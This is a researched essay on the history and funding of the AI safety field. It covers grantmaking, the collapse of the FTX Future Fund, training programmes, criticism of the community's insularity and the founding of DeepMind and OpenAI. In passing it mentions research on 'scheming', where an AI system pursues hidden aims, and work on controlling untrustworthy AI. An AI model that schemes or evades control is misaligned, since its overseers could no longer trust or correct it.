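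Karnofsky also worried about an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. To check for this, his staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. However, a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed had spent little time on the question. The check was worthwhile, but it could not have done much to correct a shared bias.

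By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI safety work, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, nearly three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year.

### How it makes a grant

Open Philanthropy relies on the judgment of individuals much more than on formal evidence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explains that it designed its process this way, because the kind of giving it practises depends on many judgment calls. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, describes a "50/40/10 rule", in force by March 2017, for the programme officers who run each area:

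- Senior staff must understand and support the case for at least 50% of an officer's grantmaking.
- Up to 40% more may go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- The officer may spend the last 10% on grants that meet neither condition, subject to basic checks.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual steps. Staff find most grantees themselves instead of waiting for applications. An investigator talks to a candidate and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the candidate's time. The investigator then writes a longer case for a manager and the leadership to approve. Staff then recommend the grant to a legally separate body, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and decides whether to pay. Over 99.5%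 of the grants that staff approve receive the money, so in practice a few employees decide. By 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from just one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

This method suits a field with little track record. A committee that wanted proof would probably have turned down the students who received $250,000 in 2019 for a summer programme that later became one of the field's main training schemes. But the method makes funding depend heavily on the opinions and working hours of very few people.

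### The smaller funders

Stephen McAleese, whose headcounts appear above, also went through the funders' public grant databases. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017, roughly 12% of its total giving. The median grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants made up much of the total.

Jaan Tallinn was the next largest funder. His Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019, gave about $53 million to AI safety in its first few years, including about $30 million in 2023. Its median grant was $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, mainly supports individuals who are retraining or doing independent research, and its median grant was $25,000. It gave about $4 million to AI safety in 2024. About 40% of its money in 2022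 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was not a fully independent source of funding.

The largest single gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins worth $665.8 million, about a hundred times what the whole field had spent in 2016. The effect on research was disproportionately small. One reader of McAleese's tally guessed that the institute might raise half that amount by selling the coins and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. McAleese roughly estimated that the institute gave $5 million in AI safety grants in 2024. Some of the money funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after Buterin.

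Public money arrived late. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The programme was open to universities and nonprofits, and covered monitoring systems for unexpected failures and working out their internal logic. At $10 million a year, it was about 1% of the foundation's computer science budget.

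### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have found a second funder on Open Philanthropy's scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund that February. It accepted only about 4% of applications but spent quickly. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that it made 262 grants, worth $132 million, across many subjects. McAleese estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August, more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in an average half-year.

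FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's whole team resigned the same day and warned that it probably could not honour its promises. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, according to ABI (2023). He denied it, but a jury convicted him in November 2023 and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

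Some grantees of the FTX Future Fund never received their money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* mentions a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge who had to drop out. Researchers at Princeton, Brown and Cornell also held grants from the fund.

Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, a failed company can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before filing, which in this case meant from mid-August. McAleese ended his count at the start of August for this reason. In February 2023 FTX told recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, though the notice did not mention the Future Fund or its grantees by name. Some researchers tried to repay before anyone could order them to. Grantees also had to decide whether it was right to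 keep money that might belong to defrauded customers.

The largest known repayment came from the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations. It agreed to return about $22 million, most or all of what FTX had given it. Grantees who had not settled and whom FTX had not sued remained at risk of claims until November 2024, when the two-year limit on such claims ran out (Molly, 2024, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*). Even people who never had to repay anything could not safely spend their grants for much of that period.

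### Two accounts of 2024

McAleese's tally for 2024 comes to $111.2 million:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's one-off grants to outside researchers | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by the AI companies | 3.0 |
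| Manifund, a crowdfunding site | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |

The list leaves out the companies' spending on their own safety teams. McAleese had estimated this at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the number of safety researchers by the average salary and then doubling it to cover other costs. The list also leaves out Britain's new government institute. It counts some money twice, because Open Philanthropy gives to other funders on the list.

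Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building. That is over two and a half times what McAleese attributes to it and more than his total for the entire field.

Nobody has reconciled the two numbers, but several differences probably contribute to the gap. McAleese worked from public grants and finished in January 2025, when some of the previous year's grants may not yet have been published. After staff approve a grant, payment alone typically takes 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a foreign university. Some grants never become public. He also tried to count only work on risks from advanced AI, whereas "field-building" and "security" can cover much more. Narrower definitions give smaller totals, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety alone at $46 million in 2024. A count from the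 public database can also be too high. For 2025, the public grants under two of the organisation's funds total about $400 million, compared with the $351 million it reports.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a third, still larger estimate. It puts philanthropy for climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which would therefore be $450 million to $750 million. It is hard to see who would have given that much, because the funders in McAleese's tally other than Open Philanthropy gave less than $50 million in total. Either the comparison uses a much broader definition, or it is very rough.

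No two of the main sources measure the same thing, so the sequence below shows the direction of the change better than its speed.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending by the whole field | AI Impacts |
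| 2017 | $10.5 million | Forecast for the whole field | AI Impacts |
| 2022, February to August | About $32 million | FTX Future Fund grants | McAleese |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy grants | McAleese |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | Grants from all listed funders | McAleese |
| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving commitments | Coefficient Giving |
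| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving commitments, expected | Coefficient Giving |

### The jump in 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was still warning that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. They also expected many new donors and wanted organisations to be large enough to use their money.

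Grants have grown in size as well as number. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That is fifteen times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field in 2017. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years. Twelve days after first speaking with Coefficient Giving's staff, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

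Farquhar's two warnings apply here as well, so the field will grow by less than its budget does. The billion dollars consists of promises, some for several years, and grantees will spend much of it in 2027 and later. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging them to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, because AI companies can offer some of the same researchers millions of dollars a year.

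### Whether one funder narrowed the field

When a field depends on one funder, researchers may drift towards whatever that funder likes, and good ideas that do not appeal to its staff may go unfunded. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which counted Open Philanthropy's grants partway through 2024, gives the most specific evidence of this. It found $28 million for technical work, of which 68% went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals. Funding for other technical work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The author feared that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems had emerged but be unable to stop anyone from building them.

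The count is approximate because it took only a few hours and relied mostly on the names of the grants. The projection also seems too low, because Open Philanthropy later reported $46 million for technical safety in the full year. Even if every dollar beyond the projected $28 million went to something other than evaluations, other technical work would have received about $27 million, 57% less than in 2022. The narrowing was therefore real, unless the two sources define technical safety very differently. It also came just after FTX's collapse, when researchers had fewer other sources of funding.

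Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, explained that the organisation had too few people who could assess technical proposals and had found it hard to hire more. When staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. His explanation is credible, since Karnofsky had said in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and Coefficient Giving still called staff time its main constraint in 2026. But a proposal that nobody has time to read goes unfunded, much as if the funder had disliked it. A hiring problem at one funder would have mattered less if there had been several large ones.

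The narrowing ended in 2025, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals across a range of technical topics and more than tripled its technical giving to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. Its funding narrowed and widened again in less time than a doctorate takes, so it is risky for a student to choose a topic by what the funder currently wants.

Open Philanthropy has also answered the broader charge that it pays people to agree with it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say that it funded people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies from the start, and regarded this as a strength. They cite two groups of grantees who published conflicting findings on whether language models make biological attacks easier. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. These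 are good examples of a funder tolerating unwelcome answers, but they would not much reassure a critic who thinks catastrophic risk is the wrong subject, because the funder chose the question in each case.

Coefficient Giving largely agrees with its critics about the concentration of funding. It has acknowledged that other donors could correct its blind spots, and that it was slow to see how better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work. Coefficient Giving has also said that Good Ventures will not support some outstanding projects, including work by some conservative groups on AI policy.

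It says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If that is right, one couple's preferences have kept money from some of the best projects. But part of the advantage comes from having a different donor. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative money, and many organisations want most of their income to come from donors other than Good Ventures, so an outside dollar can allow them to accept another from it.

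Large-scale funding made the field broader. In 2014 it consisted of one institute working on strategy and another whose technical programme had little to do with deep learning. FLI's competition and Open Philanthropy's grants brought in university groups with different methods. The field came to depend on one funder later, as that funder outgrew the rest. It supplied 57% of the money in McAleese's tally for 2024 and about 70% in 2025, based on rough estimates for the other main funders.

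That share may fall in 2026 even as Coefficient Giving's spending triples. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, could direct around $350 million if it keeps up its first-half pace. Another $250 million or so may come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Some researchers may therefore depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on the financial success of a company whose models they study.

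## How new people were recruited and trained

A student who became worried about advanced AI in 2018 could read the books, join the forums and look up career advice, but then usually had to find a sympathetic professor or apply directly to one of a few small organisations. By 2022 the community had set up campus groups, reading courses and mentored research programmes, so someone could go from a first book to a paid job within the community. Few people took every step, and many took them in a different order.

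### From a book to a job

In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped plan a first-year course at Stanford on preventing human extinction. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI would become as intelligent as people and wipe out humanity, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report syndicated in the Anchorage Daily News.

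Newcomers tended to read the same few books. In an interview on *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed, who has researched the community, lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and longtermism. Many readers moved on to LessWrong, where moderators check every newcomer's first post. In a survey cited in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 56.5% of the site's users worked in computing and 63.9% held consequentialist views, judging actions by their results.

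Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, came to AI safety through the university's effective altruism club. At first his main concern was animal farming, and he found it hard to believe that AI could destroy humanity, but the rapid progress of AI in 2022 made the warnings seem more plausible to him. That summer he founded Stanford AI Alignment, planning to recruit students broadly and then "funnel" the most promising into the field. He advertised a for-credit, student-led seminar, with free bubble tea for anyone who came to the introduction. By July 2023, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

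Similar groups appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within 18 months. Many of their leaders held an Open Philanthropy fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. The Post also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent". That figure seems too high for recruitment alone, since it exceeds McAleese's tally of all Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017.

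80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a typical career, gave career advice to students who were concerned about AI. It ranked problems by the same three criteria as Open Philanthropy and argued that AI safety was neglected, because many people worked on AI ethics but almost nobody worked on existential risk. By 2024, the vacancies on its job board included posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and in the British government. Ahmed thinks AI safety is no longer neglected, given how much money the field now receives.

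The next step was usually a reading course. An OpenAI employee wrote the curriculum for one, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which campus groups could use for their own discussions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, later took over the course. Reading courses teach the arguments and the main lines of research but don't show whether a student can do research.

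Since early 2022, MATS (originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme) has paired each scholar with an experienced researcher for a project that ends in a public presentation. Some scholars then continue for another 6 to 12 months. About five months after one such extension, a third of the scholars were doing independent research, the kind of work that the Long-Term Future Fund supports with small grants. Others had found jobs at nonprofits, companies or think tanks.

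Personal contacts helped people join research teams. Alex Altair, who selected people for his research team Dovetail, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that taking on someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to vet strangers. Training programmes therefore helped students by introducing them to people as well as teaching them skills.

### What the programmes achieved

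Most figures on results come from the programmes themselves or from websites that compile them. Two of these compilations, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs* and EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, are largely machine-generated, so their numbers are only rough guides.

Longterm Wiki reports that BlueDot has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022 and that "hundreds" of them now work in AI safety. EA Crux Project cites an analysis in which 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort worked in the field full-time. That rate cannot hold for everyone BlueDot has trained, because "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 people, or less than 15% of 7,000. The first students were probably more committed than later ones, or the analysis covered only those who could be traced.

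MATS had 213 scholars in its first five programmes, according to Longterm Wiki. The fifth, in winter 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, so the first four averaged about 38 scholars each. The summer 2025 programme had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, and a typical cohort now has about 120 scholars and 100 mentors. Applications grew even faster, about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares the programme's admission rate with Harvard's.

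The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that nearly half of the program's scholars that winter were still studying for a degree. MATS paid them $30 an hour, or $1,200 for a 40-hour week. It had cut the rate from $40 an hour in response to feedback from former scholars. Anthropic's fellowship pays $2,100 a week, according to Longterm Wiki.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows the 36 scholars who stayed on. About five months afterwards, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Three quarters had published a paper, forum post or code, and conferences had accepted work from 57% of that group, or about 15 of the 36 scholars.

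These 36 scholars had already done well enough to continue. If none of the other 27 from the winter programme found full-time safety work, the rate for the whole group would be about 35%.

| Programme | People | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, since 2022 | Over 7,000 | "Hundreds" now in AI safety | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot, 2022 cohort | Not given | 37% full-time in AI safety | EA Crux Project |
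| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 | 61% full-time in AI safety | MATS |
| MATS, former scholars | Not given | 78% in alignment work | Longterm Wiki |
| Anthropic Fellows | Not given | Over 40% hired full-time | Longterm Wiki |

The surveys of former scholars are harder to interpret. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, by which time at least 311 people had taken part. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the replies, warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to answer. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on an earlier survey, lists three former scholars who were working to make AI more capable, the outcome that most worries critics of such programmes. Others may have done the same but not replied.

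None of these figures has a comparison group. A programme that can choose from so many applicants would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing, and some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway. The same problem affects EA Crux Project's estimate that each career change costs $5,000 to $40,000, with short courses at the lower end and MATS at the upper. If half the people counted would have changed careers without help, the true cost of each career change the programmes caused is twice as high.

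People in the field also worry about which roles the recruitment system favors. EA Crux Project reports a complaint that it produces too many researchers and neglects other roles. The LessWrong post *Now What?* is about people who enter the field only to recruit others. Persuading two more people to join can seem to do more good than doing research, but no research gets done if every newcomer reasons this way.

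### Ahmed's study of the community

Ahmed had been meeting members of the AI safety community at academic and industry events since she was a graduate student at Berkeley. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she and four colleagues at Princeton began an ethnographic study of the social, intellectual and organisational practices that had built the community and kept it going. They started with the people and projects that the FTX Future Fund had paid for. Ahmed presented the work in progress at CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, along with a second study of how alignment researchers work. The first study appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

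Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where the community produces and spreads its ideas:

- Forums and career advice. Newcomers learn the vocabulary, meet people who take the subject seriously and find out where the jobs are.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, a probability they call "p(doom)". The community also has its own polling organisations, whose statistics reach journalists and policymakers.
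- Research papers. Many authors post their work online without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
- Prize competitions. Donors offer money for essays or research on questions that they choose.

The FTX Future Fund's largest competition invited outsiders to correct its thinking about the future of AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions. Entries could also win by informing a panel of *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. The fund set the questions, however, and relied partly on its preferred method, forecasting. After FTX failed, Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund, told entrants that they would probably never be paid and suggested they submit their work to Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

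Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one *epistemic community*, a network of people who share values and ways of establishing knowledge, and who influence policy through claimed expertise. The four activities reinforce one another. For instance, if forecasts put dangerous AI only a few years away, waiting months for peer review looks irresponsible, so authors publish on forums, where most readers have seen the same forecasts. Members bring these habits and assumptions to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

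This account of how the parts fit together is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what individual members believe. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they just liked the community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), she describes computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and regarded it as an ordinary grant, so the money evidently reached people who did not share the movement's beliefs.

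She is also troubled by how little the community discloses. Students can hardly judge a recruiter's motives without knowing who is recruiting them. She and her colleagues found forum users advising one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Mukobi's invitation to the Stanford seminar did not mention the movement either, although he had come to the subject through its campus club.

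The editors of the *First Monday* special issue that included the study told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers, several of which had been hard to publish. The editors thought earlier reviewers had been reluctant to let authors discuss power. That may be true, but the study criticises something very similar to this kind of review among like-minded authors.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, found two conflicting ideals of philanthropy across the effective altruism movement's causes. Some people wanted many independent donors to back technologies that might transform society, while others wanted experts to direct steady, measurable progress. People in the movement also doubted their own methods, and one called expected values "magic numbers". The study's work on AI safety draws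 on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and 15 later ones on AI safety.

### The charge of insularity

Transformer describes the main criticism of the community, which is that people who share funders, friends and forums will also come to share mistakes. The outlet discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its example is METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the AI companies it evaluates, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith. A junior researcher may still hesitate to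 criticise work by people whose friends decide who receives the next grant.

To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong; a job in alignment research is not enough. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users whose posts others have liked, so established members have more say over what newcomers read. Edwards noticed that forum comments worked like peer review, because authors revised their posts in response, but he objected that specialists outside the community had no part in it.

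The separation was sometimes deliberate. In his plan for the Stanford group, Mukobi proposed to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some academics considered the field disreputable. This may have protected the group's reputation, but it also kept students away from the people best able to find errors in the arguments.

Such separation may already have affected the research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the field's enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago,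 when researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper notes that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers that report scheming.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group, and ordinary machine-learning papers may do no better.

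David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that AI safety researchers usually give three reasons for avoiding academic journals and conferences: they already work with everyone they want to reach, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy. Researchers who believe the first have no reason to look for outside critics. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, makes a stronger case. He argues that even the fastest conferences take about three months, in which time the models under study may have changed, and that peer review in computer science is unreliable because overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews.

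The community's defenders can fairly point to its public disagreements. Krueger published his criticism on the community's main forum. A doctoral student in AI safety at Bostrom's institute argued for peer review over counting votes in *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, asked them not to defer to other people's opinions and included a question about the community's biggest mistakes. Insularity was among the answers. A community that simply enforced agreement would not have published so much criticism of itself, though even people who argue fiercely about methods can share an assumption that an outsider would question first.

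The growth in conference papers is stronger evidence against the charge. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so its conference papers usually have to satisfy reviewers from other parts of AI. Many more safety papers now do so than in 2020, and most of their authors have no visible link to the community's organisations. The MATS extension suggests that the training programmes also contributed to the increase. The charge therefore applies better to the network of nonprofits and forums than to safety research as a whole.

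The new entrants come from a limited range of disciplines. Ahmed found mainly computer scientists, engineers, statisticians, mathematicians and physicists, with some philosophers. A physicist may notice a mathematical error that a programmer would miss, but neither has much training in how governments or companies behave, which many of the community's forecasts depend on.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

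AI ethics researchers, who study present harms, would be natural outside critics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) traces their work to studies of algorithmic bias, critical theory and the sociology of science, and alignment research to control theory and a community focused on existential risk. The two groups have often had little contact and have often talked past each other.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are by looking at who writes papers together. They report that among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would be about 50% if people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random.

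The 83.1% probably overstates it, however. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning that their papers used keywords from both fields, and the published numbers appear to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' stayed within their own field. For every collaboration between the fields, this implies 0.735/0.265, or about 2.77, among safety authors and 0.682/0.318, or about 2.14, among ethics authors. The share within either field is then:

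(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure and leaves no collaborations for a third group. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. If they excluded the mixed authors, the figure covers only specialists and leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide.

Their more worrying finding is that the links between the fields are fragile. Just 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, fewer than a tenth of the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7%. Contact between the fields could therefore weaken considerably if a few people changed jobs or topics.

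The two fields overlap more in what they study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics authors wrote more about injustice and harms that had already occurred, and safety authors more about risks from future capabilities. Both groups worried about systems that nobody can inspect, results that nobody can reproduce and weak governance. Some of the contrast comes from the sampling. All the ethics papers came from two conferences, whereas most of the safety papers came from a search of selected organisations and individual researchers.

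They recommend that the two groups start with these shared problems and leave their philosophical differences unresolved. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggests another place to start. Both fields aim to protect people from harm, but neither collects enough evidence directly from people through interviews, surveys or experiments.

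## How the ideas entered the AI companies

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build very capable AI while believing it could be catastrophically dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI safety community had introduced several of the founders to the idea that AI posed such a danger. It also supplied the companies with investors, directors, researchers and one of their most important training methods.

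### DeepMind and its early investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, who was already funding Yudkowsky's institute. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay very critical of the community, says Thiel met Hassabis at one of the institute's events. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, says Yudkowsky helped introduce them.

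Jaan Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) that the AI developers he talked to didn't necessarily know about the problem Yudkowsky's institute had raised. He then approached Hassabis. In a talk on the Future of Life Institute's website, he describes this as one of two "handles" he pulled, the other being the Cambridge centre he co-founded. His role is easy to exaggerate, though, because he was not among DeepMind's first backers. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a forum thread in which he corrected a misleading sentence. The stake gave him a reason to talk to the founders but was too small to give him any control over them.

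Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger of AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. He thought the team would have time to be careful if nobody else was close.

The plan failed within two years. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account of a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed a rival. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

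### The fears behind OpenAI

The rival was OpenAI, and Musk gave his version of its origins in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing the company of betraying its founding mission. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for worrying that machines might replace humanity.

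Emails released in the case show how the same fear led to a plan. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he suggested that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that five people should govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who was about to become the AI safety field's largest funder. By November Altman was promising a bylaw requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

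OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. Yudkowsky did not welcome the credit, because he thought the launch had badly damaged humanity's chances.

OpenAI's founders publicly answered the danger of concentrated power by proposing to spread AI as widely as possible. Many people in the community thought this made things worse, because if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk, who agreed, that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. Sutskever still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment.

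Within two years, OpenAI's founders were worrying about each other. Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to him that they both worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure that might let Musk become a dictator. The quoted line appears in the court exhibits collected by Tech Emails. Musk left the board in February 2018.

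Each of these people had the same seemingly sincere reason for building a dangerous technology: someone less trustworthy would otherwise build it. Anyone who distrusts the newest company can use the same reasoning to start another.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI says Musk gave its nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). If those totals include the grant, it made up roughly a fifth of the donations.

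When OpenAI asked for help with safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a much bigger partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that only studied the risks. A funder with a board seat would understand what was happening at OpenAI and could press for alignment research and policy analysis. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on openness, but by 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

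The page announcing the grant also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

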